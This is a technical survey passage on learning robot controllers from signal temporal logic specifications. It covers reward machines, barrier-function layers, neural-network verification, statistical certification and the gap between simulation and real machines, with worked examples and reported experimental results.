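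In the harder test by Aksaray and colleagues, an agent on a grid of 16 cells had to visit regions A and B within every three-step window, and its moves sometimes took it to an unintended cell. After 2,000 training runs, the controller trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of tests. The controller trained to maximise the probability of satisfaction did so in only 73.2%, even though the test measures that probability. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to robustness rewarding a near miss more than a large violation.

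### Remembering what the formula needs

The reward at each step of this test depends on the last three cells, so Aksaray and colleagues include that history in the state, which also gives the controller the memory it needs. The grid has 16 cells but 676 possible three-cell histories. With an 11-step window, it would have about 3.3 billion.

Most of that history is unnecessary, because checking whether the agent has visited A within the window requires only the number of steps since the last visit. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore add one number, called a flag, for each subformula. With an 11-step window, a flag that records the time since the last visit takes at most 12 values, so the grid has at most 16 × 12 × 12 = 2,304 states. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses such flags in a problem that also has a separate objective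 to minimise. Both methods handle only formulas with two layers of temporal operators.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* extends this idea to arbitrarily nested formulas. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards. Bozkurt and colleagues add timers to it to handle STL. In their example, a robot must eventually reach the region from 3 to 5 and, from then on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The controller has an extra action that marks the start of this final phase. Each later exit starts a new timer, and if the timer runs out before the robot returns, the machine enters a rejecting state.

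The machine also replaces true-or-false predicates with probabilities. At position 3.1, barely inside the region, it counts the robot as inside with a probability of 0.6. It moves half of the remaining 0.4 to a new timer and keeps the other half to detect later exits. The reward at each step is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. The controller receives the timers and probabilities along with the robot's state, so the reward no longer depends on anything the controller can't observe.

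Bozkurt and colleagues tested this on a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands. A position signal had to go above 3 and then below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The harder version also required the signal to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. The competing methods received robustness as a reward at every step, and either took the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal as input or used a recurrent network. All methods trained with PPO for 400,000 steps.

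On the easier formula, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%, and the competitors matched it on only one of the arms. On the harder formula, it stayed at or near the optimum, while the competitors' rates dropped substantially. The comparison changes both the memory and the reward, so it does not show how much each contributes. A competitor with the full 500-step history has all the information it needs, which suggests that memory alone is not enough.

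The memory is also finite. It held 50 timers in the experiments, and the program discards any timers beyond the limit along with their share of the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a controller with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But that return requires full reward at every step, so a controller that needs time to reach its goal always has a lower return.

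Reward machines can also bring back the problems of hand-designed rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to trigger the transitions but leaves the choice of rewards to the designer. A cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. It received a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some controllers settled near A, because leaving risked dropping the pole and losing a steady reward.

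Their remedy was another formula, which ends the run if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row:

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

With this rule, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, which means they completed the task. Without it, some stayed at around 800. Here STL describes a known failure, so the designer must have seen it first.

### A moving region to stay inside

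Another approach removes the history by deciding in advance where the system should be at each moment. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first convert the formula into a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. The tube is valid if every trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(k) and radius r(k), the reward at step k is

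r(k) − (distance from sₖ to c(k))

multiplied by a constant. It is positive inside the tube and largest at the centre. It depends only on the state and the time, so the controller needs a clock but no other memory.

For the point on the line, which must reach 2 within three steps without passing 3, a valid tube has centres 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.5 and a radius of 0.5. The controller with θ = 0.4 stays inside. With θ = 0.5, the point moves to 1.5 on its first step and leaves the tube, although it satisfies the formula. Staying in the tube is therefore a stricter requirement than satisfying the formula. If the formula allows alternatives, such as visiting either of two places, choosing a tube also fixes which alternative the controller will learn.

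The rewards are still summed, so the mismatch remains. The positions 0.8, 1.6 and 1.9 miss the deadline but earn 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1, a total of 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 earned by the positions 0.5, 1.3 and 2.2, which meet the deadline and earn 0.2 each. The mismatch is harmless if the machine can follow the centre of the tube closely, but the definition of a valid tube ignores the dynamics, so a tube may require movements that the machine cannot make.

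Jagabathula and colleagues trained controllers with SAC for a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft. The cart had to swing its pole upright within 5 seconds, keep it within 15° of vertical and visit two regions at set times. The cart's position briefly left the tube between 10 and 12 seconds, when it had to be in the first region. They report that the trajectory still satisfied the formula but note that such an excursion could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting. They show only example trajectories and do not report satisfaction rates or compare their method with another learner.

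The method keeps control inputs within the actuators' limits because the network's output range is bounded. An existing formula-based controller for the same spacecraft task exceeded those limits. Computing the tubes took a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour.

### Learning a model first

Instead of doing without derivatives, an engineer can train a neural network to predict the next state and then differentiate through that network. *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* alternates between the two kinds of training:

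1. Run the system with random actions and record every transition.
2. Train the model to predict each next state from the state and action.
3. Simulate the controller in the learned model, backpropagate the robustness and improve the controller's weights.
4. Run the improved controller on the real system, add the new transitions to the data and return to step 2.

The fourth step matters because random actions rarely take a robot where the task requires it to go. A better controller visits more useful states, and the data from those states improves the model there.

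If a model's errors raise the score, optimisation will produce a controller that relies on them. To limit this, the program switches off a random 5% of the model's nodes in each simulated run, so that the controller trains on many slightly different models. During real runs, a safety calculation uses the differences between such models' predictions to estimate uncertainty, and keeps a larger distance from obstacles where the uncertainty is high.

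The main test used a simulated Baxter arm with 14 state variables and seven motor torques. Within six seconds, the arm had to pause at a pick-up region and then at a drop-off region while avoiding an obstacle, the table and the robot's body. *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* reports these rates from 100 random starts after each cycle:

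| Cycle | Satisfied the formula, with safety calculation | Satisfied the formula, without | Unsafe, with | Unsafe, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| 2 | 2% | 14% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 83% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The safety calculation avoided some collisions early on, but it also prevented some successes by changing the controller's actions. Training used 180 runs of the system, 100 of them with random actions. Aksaray and colleagues used 2,000 runs for a task that was much easier, according to the paper. The same method trained three real wheeled robots in a fire-fighting exercise with about 13 minutes of driving, and the robots then succeeded in all 20 tests.

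A learned model can be used to plan actions directly, without training a neural controller. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) use one in model predictive control, which replans at every step. They tested the method in simulation on a pick-and-place arm and on adaptive cruise control. Replanning requires more computation during operation than running a trained controller.

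### What derivatives are worth

*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, although its method needs a differentiable simulator. The method trains 64 neural controllers together on smooth robustness, using the scheme of shared gradients and repulsion that an earlier paper applied to lists of actions. It measures how similar the controllers are by comparing their actions in the same situations, because two networks with very different weights can behave alike.

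An untrained controller almost never succeeds at these tasks. In "unlock", a small drone must hover in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next 2 seconds and then fly home. In "random cue", a signal shown for one second selects a region that the robot must first avoid and then occupy. In "pillar pull", the drone must knock away two of five pillars without toppling the plate they support. The table gives mean satisfaction rates over six training runs, each tested from 1,000 starts.

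| Task | 64 controllers | One controller | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, unlock | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Drone, random cue | 71.9% | 68.6% | 14.0% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Drone, ping-pong | 11.3% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drone, pillar pull | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Arm, random cue | 99.98% | 93.2% | 83.3% | 25.0% | 96.7% |
| Arm, ping-pong | 35.8% | 7.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0.3% |

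TD-MPC2, which learns its own model and plans with it, nearly matched or slightly beat the new method on both random-cue tasks without access to the simulator's derivatives. The three competitors trained on detailed stepwise rewards that Zheng and colleagues developed with a coding assistant, so the results in the table reflect differences in rewards as well as algorithms.

Another experiment partly separates the effects of the derivatives and the formula. When Zheng and colleagues kept the derivatives and the 64 controllers but replaced the formula with a stepwise reward, "unlock" succeeded 45.2% of the time, about half the rate with the formula. The derivatives also mattered a great deal, because when they instead estimated the gradient of that reward from small random changes to the weights, success was at most 0.5% on the three drone tasks they tried.

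The reason is that a derivative-free learner gets only one number from each run and has to infer which changes to the weights would raise it, while backpropagation computes the effect of every weight from the same run. If the machine's equations are already known, direct differentiation needs no real runs. The learned model needed 180 runs, and Baxter's toast-making took 800. The reward-machine experiments used at least 800 simulated runs per controller. These tasks differ too much to rank the methods precisely, but it is plausible that learning with a model takes fewer runs than learning without one, because every recorded transition improves the model, even when the run fails.

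Training with exact derivatives can still get stuck in local optima. A single controller trained on the simulator's exact derivatives never solved "unlock", while a group of 64 solved it most of the time. The group also used 64 times as many simulated runs, so the benefit may not come only from the controllers' influence on one another. Reinforcement learning explores by adding randomness, which can carry a controller across a small barrier that would stop gradient ascent. But it can get stuck too, as it did with the cart that stayed near region A.

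Reinforcement learning has its clearest advantage where the derivatives are misleading, as with the four-legged robot Ant, on which the gradient-based method failed completely in Meng and colleagues' tests. It can also work with discrete actions and with simulators that the engineer cannot inspect or modify.

"Model-free" methods still need a good deal of prior knowledge. Someone has to measure every quantity in the formula during each run, return the system to a suitable starting state and tolerate failures. Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training so that the arm could pass through the toaster's position without being damaged. Learning a model reduces the number of failures but adds assumptions. The Baxter controller uses a model in which the next state depends linearly on the torques, and the program already included the formula for calculating the hand's position from the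 joint angles.

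## From a good score to a guarantee

A controller with positive scores from every sampled start may still fail from others, as θ = 0.4 does when the point on the line starts from −2. To cover the untested starts, engineers can restrict the controller's actions while it runs, prove that the score is positive for the whole set of starts, or test enough random starts to show that failures are rare.

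### Barrier functions

A control barrier function turns "never enter this region" into a limit on the current action. It is a function b of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is allowed to be. In continuous time, the action must satisfy

db/dt + p·b ≥ 0

for some multiplier p > 0. Far from the boundary b is large, so it may fall quickly. On the boundary b is zero and may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross.

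Suppose the point on the line moves continuously at speed u and must not pass 3. Then b = 3 − x. Since b changes at the rate −u, the condition becomes u ≤ p(3 − x). With p = 1, the point may move at up to 1 unit per second at position 2, but only 0.1 units per second at position 2.9. A larger p lets it brake later.

In many machines, the controller sets acceleration instead of speed, so the action does not appear in db/dt. A high-order barrier function applies the condition again, this time to db/dt + p·b. For the point with velocity v, acceleration a and both multipliers equal to 1, this gives a ≤ (3 − x) − 2v. A point 1 metre from the limit and moving towards it at 1 m/s must therefore brake at 1 m/s² or more.

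"Eventually" needs a barrier that moves. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023), in *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet*, give each predicate h(x) ≥ 0 its own barrier. If the predicate does not hold yet, they add a term that changes with time:

b(x, t) = h(x) + γ(t)

The term γ starts high enough to make b positive and falls to zero or below by the deadline. To move the point from 0 to 2 within 3 seconds, one could choose γ(t) = 2.1 − 0.7t. Then b = x + 0.1 − 0.7t, and keeping b above zero means keeping x above a bound that rises from −0.1 to 2 over the 3 seconds. For an "always" whose window opens later, γ decays exponentially and drops just below zero by the time the window opens.

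The program deletes a barrier once the system has reached the goal within its window, or once an "always" window has closed. Without this rule, a robot could not leave its first goal to visit the second.

This construction does not cover "until", "or" or nested temporal operators. Handling "or" would require a way to choose which half to enforce, and a nested formula such as "always eventually" would need a new moving barrier after each visit.

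### A network layer that enforces the barriers

BarrierNet is a last layer that adjusts the action proposed by the rest of the network. If the network proposes r, the layer in its simplest form solves

minimise (u − r)² over all actions u that satisfy every barrier condition

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly at every step. The dynamics must be known and linear in the action u, so that each barrier condition is a linear constraint on u.

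For the point with only the limit at 3, the solution is the smaller of r and p(3 − x), which we can differentiate during training. When r is smaller, a change in r changes the solution by the same amount. When the barrier limits the action, a small change in r has no effect, but a change in p does. Liu and colleagues therefore train the multipliers and the shape of γ along with the network's other weights. A small extra network chooses these values from the starting state, and its output functions keep them within the ranges that the proof requires.

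They tested the method on a simulated robot that controls its acceleration in a plane. It had to visit one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds, while avoiding two obstacles. With BarrierNet, the average robustness was positive from the first training iteration. An ordinary network took about 150 iterations to reach a positive average and ended with a lower score. Untrained barriers with random valid parameters also satisfied the formula, but the robot only touched the edge of the second region. After training, it reached the centre.

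### When no action satisfies every barrier

The 2023 proof shows that the formula is satisfied if the action taken at every moment meets every barrier condition, but it does not show that such an action always exists. The robot in that experiment had unlimited acceleration, which hides much of this problem.

Suppose the point's motor limits its speed to 0.8 per second. The point can reach position 2 in 2.5 seconds, well before the deadline. But if training produces γ(t) = 2.1 − 1.05t, the floor reaches 2 after only 2 seconds. At the start b is 0.1, so with p = 1 the barrier requires a speed of at least 0.95. This exceeds the motor's limit, so the quadratic program has no solution even though the task is easy.

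Raising p to 3 lowers the demand to 0.75, which the motor can meet. But the floor still closes on the point at 0.25 per second, even when the point moves at full speed, so the 0.1 margin is gone after 0.4 seconds. After that no multiplier helps, and only a slower floor would have avoided the problem.

Barriers can also conflict with one another. If a robot must visit two circular regions, each barrier confines it to a circle that shrinks towards its goal. Liu and colleagues require the two circles to still overlap at the first deadline. They assume circular goal regions so that they only need to check that the sum of the radii is at least the distance between the centres. The check covers only pairs of regions, though, and three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.

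The 2025 successor, *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, trains the controller to avoid cases where the quadratic program has no solution. It lets the multipliers change during the run and adds two requirements to the formula: the action must stay within the motor's limits, and the barrier quantities that keep the program solvable must stay positive. The robustness of this larger formula then falls when the program comes close to having no solution.

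On the same navigation task, now with limited acceleration, robustness reached about 0.45 with multipliers that stayed fixed during each run, about 0.6 with multipliers that adapted to the robot's position, and about 0.7 with adaptive multipliers and the feasibility requirements. Without those requirements, the adaptive version sometimes violated the acceleration limits during training, while the full version kept a positive score throughout. In a later test where the robot had to go out and come back, controllers with and without memory both succeeded, but the one with memory took a shorter way back and changed its acceleration more smoothly.

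The guarantee is still conditional on the quadratic program having a solution at every moment. The paper's training score encourages this but does not enforce it, so the evidence that an unseen start will work is again a positive score on sampled starts. The barriers do stop the controller from choosing a bad action whenever a permitted one exists. If none exists, the layer has no valid action to output, and the engineer needs a fallback such as an emergency stop.

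The proof also assumes that the action changes continuously, but the layer computes an action every 0.1 seconds and holds it in between. With p = 15, a point at 2.8 may move at 3 per second, which takes it to 3.1, past the limit, before the next update. In the 2025 experiments, several trajectories of the controller with fixed multipliers went through an obstacle, which the barrier should have prevented. The untrained barriers, which had satisfied the formula in the 2023 study, now missed the second region. The paper attributes that failure to the gaps between updates and leaves a remedy to future work.

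### The formula as a neural network

Exhaustive verification is an attempt to prove that a finished controller's score is positive from every starting state in a set. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) does this by writing the formula as a neural network, called STL2NN. The formula determines every weight in this network, so none are learned.

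The construction needs only minima and maxima, which STL2NN writes exactly with ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), the function that LB4TL smooths:

min(x, y) = ½ [ ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x) ]

The first two terms add up to x + y, and the last two subtract the distance between x and y. Half of the result is the minimum of x and y. Changing the last two signs to plus gives the maximum.

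When the point on the line starts from 0 with θ = 0.4, the goal part scores 0.352 and the limit part scores 0.648. The four ReLU outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0.296, so the network returns ½(1 − 0.296) = 0.352, which is the exact robustness. For longer lists, STL2NN combines numbers in pairs, as LB4TL does.

The verifier connects this network to one copy of the controller and the dynamics for each time step. If the controller is a ReLU network and the dynamics are linear or given by a ReLU network, such as one learned from data, the result is one large ReLU network that maps the starting state to the score. Proving the formula for every starting state in the set then means proving that this network's output is positive for all of them, and tools for bounding the outputs of ReLU networks already exist.

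### A proof for the point on the line

For starts between −6 and 2, the worst-case search found the weight θ = 0.536. Each step multiplies the gap to position 3 by 0.464, so the whole range of starts moves as follows:

| Step | Lowest position | Highest position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.176 | 2.536 |
| 2 | 1.062 | 2.785 |
| 3 | 2.101 | 2.900 |

At step 3 every position is at least 2.101, so the goal part's score is at least 0.101. No position exceeds 2.900, so the limit part's score is at least 0.0999. The minimum of the two is positive, which proves that the requirement holds for every start between −6 and 2.

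A cruder calculation cannot rule out a collision. The next position is x + 0.536(3 − x). If a program bounds the two terms separately, the first lies between −6 and 2 and the second between 0.536 and 4.824, which gives an upper bound of 6.824 on their sum. Reaching that bound would require x to be 2 in the first term and −6 in the second, which is impossible because both terms contain the same x. The program therefore reports a possible collision that cannot happen.

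This error grows with every step, because the true range shrinks to 46.4% of its width while the calculated range widens by 53.6%. Cutting the starting states into 150 equal pieces and checking each one separately would repair the proof here, because the error is proportional to the width of the piece. With the same number of cuts in each direction, a two-dimensional state would need 22,500 pieces and a 12-dimensional one about 10²⁶. Real tools describe sets in ways that preserve much of the relationship between variables, and they cut up the starting states only where they have to.

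For controllers with other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues propose using a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast the score can change as the start moves. If a sampled start has a positive score ρ, every start less than ρ/L away also has a positive score. For the point with θ = 0.536, L is 0.0999 across the range. The start −2 scores 0.4995, so testing it covers all starts between −7 and 3. With the looser bound L = 1, the same test would cover only starts within about half a unit, and the ends of the range would need samples every 0.2. The main difficulty is computing a tight bound for a real network.

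### Horizon and dimension

If n ReLUs in the combined network are on for some starting states and off for others, the score can have up to 2ⁿ linear pieces. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

Long tasks make the network very large. The controller for landing a quadrotor has 50 hidden units in three layers, and the task has 1,500 steps, so the combined network would contain 75,000 controller units in 4,500 layers before counting the dynamics or the formula. The controller also uses tanh instead of ReLU. Hashemi and colleagues say they did not use exhaustive methods on their long tasks because of the depth, the state dimension and the activation functions.

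*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly comparison of verification tools, covers more typical problems. It describes five tools applied to 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. In one, a car must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. Its controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the tool has to follow 50 decisions. In another, a unicycle-like vehicle must reach a small target within 10 seconds, also after 50 decisions, from starting positions that fill a square only 0.05 units wide. These guarantees are useful, but verifying a drone that may take off anywhere on a landing pad and fly for several minutes is much harder.

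The comparison also shows how much a proof depends on the model. Four of the tools hold the controller's action constant between updates, as a digital controller would. The fifth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this difference made the results diverge on two benchmarks.

### Counting failures in 100,000 runs

A statistical test avoids the computation needed to track whole sets of states. It treats the controller and simulator as a black box, so it works with any number of state variables and any type of network, as long as a program can simulate the runs. However, it can't guarantee that the controller will satisfy the specification from a given initial state.

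Hashemi and colleagues draw m starting states independently from a chosen distribution and simulate one trajectory from each. They compute the negated robustness R = −ρ of each trajectory, so that negative values mean satisfaction, and sort the values from lowest to highest. If the ℓ-th value R_ℓ is negative, any new trajectory with a value below R_ℓ also satisfies the formula. They then need to know δ, the probability that a new trajectory's value falls below R_ℓ.

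To find out, replace each value by the share of all possible trajectories that lie below it. If ties are negligible, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the controller or the formula. The probability δ is then simply the ℓ-th smallest of m such numbers, which follows a known distribution:

δ ~ Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ)

Its mean is ℓ/(m + 1). With m = 100,000 and ℓ = 99,991, the mean is 0.9999 and the standard deviation about 0.00003.

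δ is below its mean of about 0.9999 almost half the time, so a claim that the satisfaction rate is at least 99.99% would have only 54% confidence. Hashemi and colleagues therefore lower the claim by about three standard deviations and state, with 99.5% confidence, that a new trajectory satisfies the formula with a probability of at least 99.98%.

Counting failures gives the same numbers. The 99,991st value in ascending order is the tenth from the top, so if it is negative, at most nine of the 100,000 trajectories violate the formula. Consider how often a worse controller would pass this test:

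| True failure rate | Expected failures in 100,000 runs | Chance of nine or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 46% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 0.5% |

A controller that fails 0.01% of the time passes the test almost half the time, so passing is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%. A controller that fails 0.02% of the time would almost never pass. The 99.5% therefore describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that this particular controller is good.

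An engineer can use the robustness scores to certify a margin as well as satisfaction, which a plain count of failures doesn't allow. If the tenth-lowest robustness in the test is 0.05, then by the same argument at least 99.98% of new trajectories score above 0.05, again with 99.5% confidence.

Confirming a very small failure rate takes many runs. Even if every run succeeds, it takes about 5.3 million runs to show with 99.5% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million. A success rate of 99.98% may not be enough for a busy system, because a fleet making 10,000 trips a day could still have two violations daily.

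The result also applies only to starts drawn from the same distribution as the test starts. Suppose a controller for the point on the line fails from every start from −6 to −5.9995 but succeeds from every other start up to 2. If the test starts are drawn uniformly from the whole range, the controller fails in 0.00625% of runs and passes the test about nine times out of ten. But if the real machine always starts from a dock at −6, the controller fails on every run.

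### Retraining on counterexamples

A failed check is useful because it can produce a counterexample, a specific start from which the controller violates its formula. Training can then continue as a cycle:

1. Train the controller until all starts in the training set have positive scores.
2. Look for a violating start, with a verifier, a falsification search or random tests.
3. Check that the violation is real, add the start to the training set and keep the old ones.
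4. Continue training from the current weights and repeat the check.

The confirmation in step 3 matters because a verifier that overestimates the reachable states can raise false alarms, as the crude calculation for the point did. Retraining on a false alarm wastes effort when splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces may be enough to complete the proof. Ordinary simulation also has small numerical errors. CORA, one of the tools in the 2025 comparison, simulates random runs to look for violations, then confirms any it finds with a rigorous calculation.

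Adding one start may fix the controller only near that start, so it can help to add several nearby starts as well. The new weights can also break behaviour that worked before, so the next check has to cover the whole set again.

If the cycle ends because a sound verifier has finished without finding a violation, the controller is proven to satisfy the specification over the whole set. A search that runs out of time does not prove this, and Liu and colleagues note that earlier training methods based on falsification cannot guarantee satisfaction.

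Once failed test runs are added to the training data, the old test no longer measures performance on unseen starting states, so each new controller needs a fresh set of test trajectories. Repeated testing also gives bad controllers more chances to pass. If ten successive versions all fail more than 0.02% of the time, and each has a 0.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can approach 5%. Requiring a stricter confidence level in each round corrects for this.

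### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier layer | Every run in which the layer always finds an action | A supported formula, valid barriers, and updates frequent enough to prevent violations in between |
| Exhaustive verification | Every start in the chosen set, up to the formula's horizon | A sound tool, and a controller and dynamics that it can handle |
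| Statistical test | At least 99.98% of starts from the test distribution, with 99.5% confidence | Independent test starts, and the same distribution of starts in use |

All three also assume that the formula expresses what the engineer wants and that the controller receives the correct state. If the formula is checked only at discrete steps, a robot could still hit an obstacle between steps.

The most demanding assumption is that the dynamics in the proof or test match those of the real system. The proof for θ = 0.536 covers every start from −6 to 2, but only if each action moves the point by exactly the intended amount. If a worn motor moves it only 80% as far, the point starting at −6 finishes at 1.32 and misses its goal by 0.68. The proof is still correct for the original dynamics, and 100,000 more simulations with those dynamics would not reveal the problem.

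If the tests were run on the real machine, the statistical argument would not need a model. But 100,000 runs of the quadrotor that lands after 75 seconds would take 87 days of non-stop flying.

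## When the real dynamics differ from the training dynamics

A controller with a high robustness score can still satisfy its specification when the real machine differs slightly from the training dynamics, and an engineer can calculate how large a difference it tolerates. For larger differences, engineers vary the dynamics during training, correct the controller while it runs, or test it on hardware.

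### Five kinds of change

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) defines the gap between simulation and reality as a controller's performance in the simulator minus its performance on the same measure in the real world. For a controller trained to satisfy a formula, that measure can be the satisfaction rate.

Deployment can differ from training in several ways. The machine may start from a state that training did not sample. Noise may push it off course or disturb its sensors. The equations may have the right form but a wrong parameter, such as the mass of a load or the strength of a motor. They may also leave something out. Da and colleagues point out that most simulators carry out an action the instant the controller chooses it, while real mechanical parts respond with a delay. The surroundings may change too, as when a shirt-folding robot stopped succeeding after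 someone reorganised its laboratory.

On real machines, several of these changes often occur at once. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary rewards to train controllers for a robot arm and a remote-controlled race car in simulation. Both controllers succeeded in simulation. The real arm found its cube and reached for it but often failed to lift it, because the simulator's contact forces and camera images were inaccurate. The real car often drove past its parking spot.

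### How much error a positive score tolerates

Suppose that, at every state the real machine visits, its next state differs from the model's prediction by at most δ. Let eₖ be the distance between the real and the simulated state at step k. Both runs start from the same state, so e₀ = 0. After that, each step adds up to δ of new error, and the existing distance carries over. If the controller and the training dynamics together stretch any difference by at most a factor Λ per step, then

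eₖ₊₁ ≤ Λeₖ + δ

Repeating this K times gives

e_K ≤ δ(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^(K−1)) = δ(Λ^K − 1)/(Λ − 1)

or Kδ if Λ = 1. The limits for earlier steps are smaller. Suppose also that every predicate has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its value changes by at most L times the distance the state moves. A minimum or maximum cannot change by more than its inputs do, so the score of the whole formula falls by at most

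Lδ(Λ^K − 1)/(Λ − 1)

The table gives the largest possible fall in robustness for L = 1 and δ = 0.001. A trajectory whose robustness in simulation is greater than this fall also satisfies the formula on the real machine.

| Λ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.013 | 2.6 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

With Λ = 0.95, a robustness score of 0.02 is enough to guarantee that a task of any length satisfies its specification, whereas with Λ = 1.05, even a score of 0.5 gives no guarantee after 67 steps. Λ also bounds the factor by which the chain rule scales gradients at each step of the backward pass, so a closed loop with exploding gradients can amplify small model errors too.

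For the point on the line, Λ is 1 − θ with feedback and 1 with a fixed list of actions. With feedback and θ = 0.45, the score is 0.5, and an error of δ per step can lower it by at most 1.85δ over three steps. The point therefore still meets the requirement with an error of up to 0.27 per step in either direction. The bound is tight here, because a steady backward push of 0.27 leaves the point almost exactly at position 2.

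Using the bound on a real machine is harder. An engineer can estimate δ by comparing the model's predictions with recorded movements, but the recordings may miss the states where the model is least accurate. Λ has to hold for every difference that might arise, and contact can make it very large. For example, when a drone hits a ball, a few millimetres can decide whether the ball reaches its target. The meaning of the score also depends on L. If someone writes the limit as 10(3 − x) ≥ 0, then L is 10, and a score of 0.5 allows the position to move by only 0.05.

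### A weak motor

Suppose the point's motor delivers only a fraction g of each commanded displacement:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + g·uₖ

Each step then closes a fraction gθ of the remaining gap, and the point finishes at 3 − 3(1 − gθ)³. It reaches position 2 only if gθ is at least 0.307. The controller trained to a score of 0.037 has θ = 0.315, so it fails once g drops below about 0.97, a loss of just over 3% of the motor's strength. The controller trained to a score of 0.5 has θ = 0.45 and works until g drops below about 0.68. If the machine instead replays that controller's actions as a fixed list, it fails when g is below 0.8, because the listed actions add up to 2.5 and the point must travel at least 2.

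The error bound also guarantees success only down to 0.8 for the feedback controller. The bound allows for the largest error at every step, but a weak motor falls short mainly on the first step, when the action is largest.

A higher score does not always mean more tolerance. With a weight of 0.55, the controller scores only 0.27 because the point finishes close to the limit, but it tolerates a weaker motor than it does with a weight of 0.45. The table compares three weights under one change at a time.

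| | θ = 0.315 | θ = 0.45 | θ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the training dynamics | 0.037 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Lowest start that still works | −0.1 | −3.0 | −8.0 |
| Largest tolerable error per step | 0.017 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Weakest motor that still works | 97% | 68% | 56% |
| Final position if actions take effect one step late | 1.89 (fails) | 2.70 | 3.30 (fails) |
| Lowest upper limit that still works | 2.04 | 2.50 | 2.73 |

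A proof can fail when the real system has a delay that the model left out. Without a delay, the point never passes 3 for any weight θ between 0 and 1. With a delay of one step, the point first stands still and then makes two moves, both computed from position 0. It finishes at 6θ, which is past 3 for any weight above 0.5. Even with θ = 0.45, the point reaches 3.44 at step 4, though the formula no longer applies by then.

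The robustness score measures how far the positions can shift before they violate the specification, so it is a good predictor of how strong a steady push a controller can tolerate. A change in the motor shifts the positions by different amounts for different controllers, so a controller with a higher score may not tolerate a larger change.

### Stopping at the first positive score

Hashemi and colleagues trained both of their quadrotor controllers only until the robustness scores were positive. This leaves no known allowance for model error, although an engineer who wants more clearance can write it into the formula.

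Adding a safety margin can take little extra training. For the point on the line, one more update raises the score from 0.037 to 0.351, and the controller then tolerates a motor as weak as 77% of full strength, instead of 97%. In the quadrotor landing task, an update took about five seconds, although more updates would not necessarily have kept raising the score.

The loss in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung and Pavone, 2022) still rewards raising the robustness score above zero, but it weights changes in a positive score at one-hundredth of changes in a negative one. This directs training towards failures, which is sensible while some starting states still fail, but gives little incentive to build a margin once they all succeed.

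### Noise with and without feedback

Hashemi and colleagues tested how much feedback helps against noise. A point moving in a plane had to spend six consecutive steps in each of two goal regions and avoid an unsafe region throughout a run of about 50 steps. They added a random displacement with a standard deviation of 0.0314 in each direction at every step, and varied the starting position very slightly. The table gives the satisfaction rates over 1,000 noisy runs.

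| | Open-loop control | Feedback controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 3.7% | 65.4% |
| Trained with noise | 5.4% | 94.4% |

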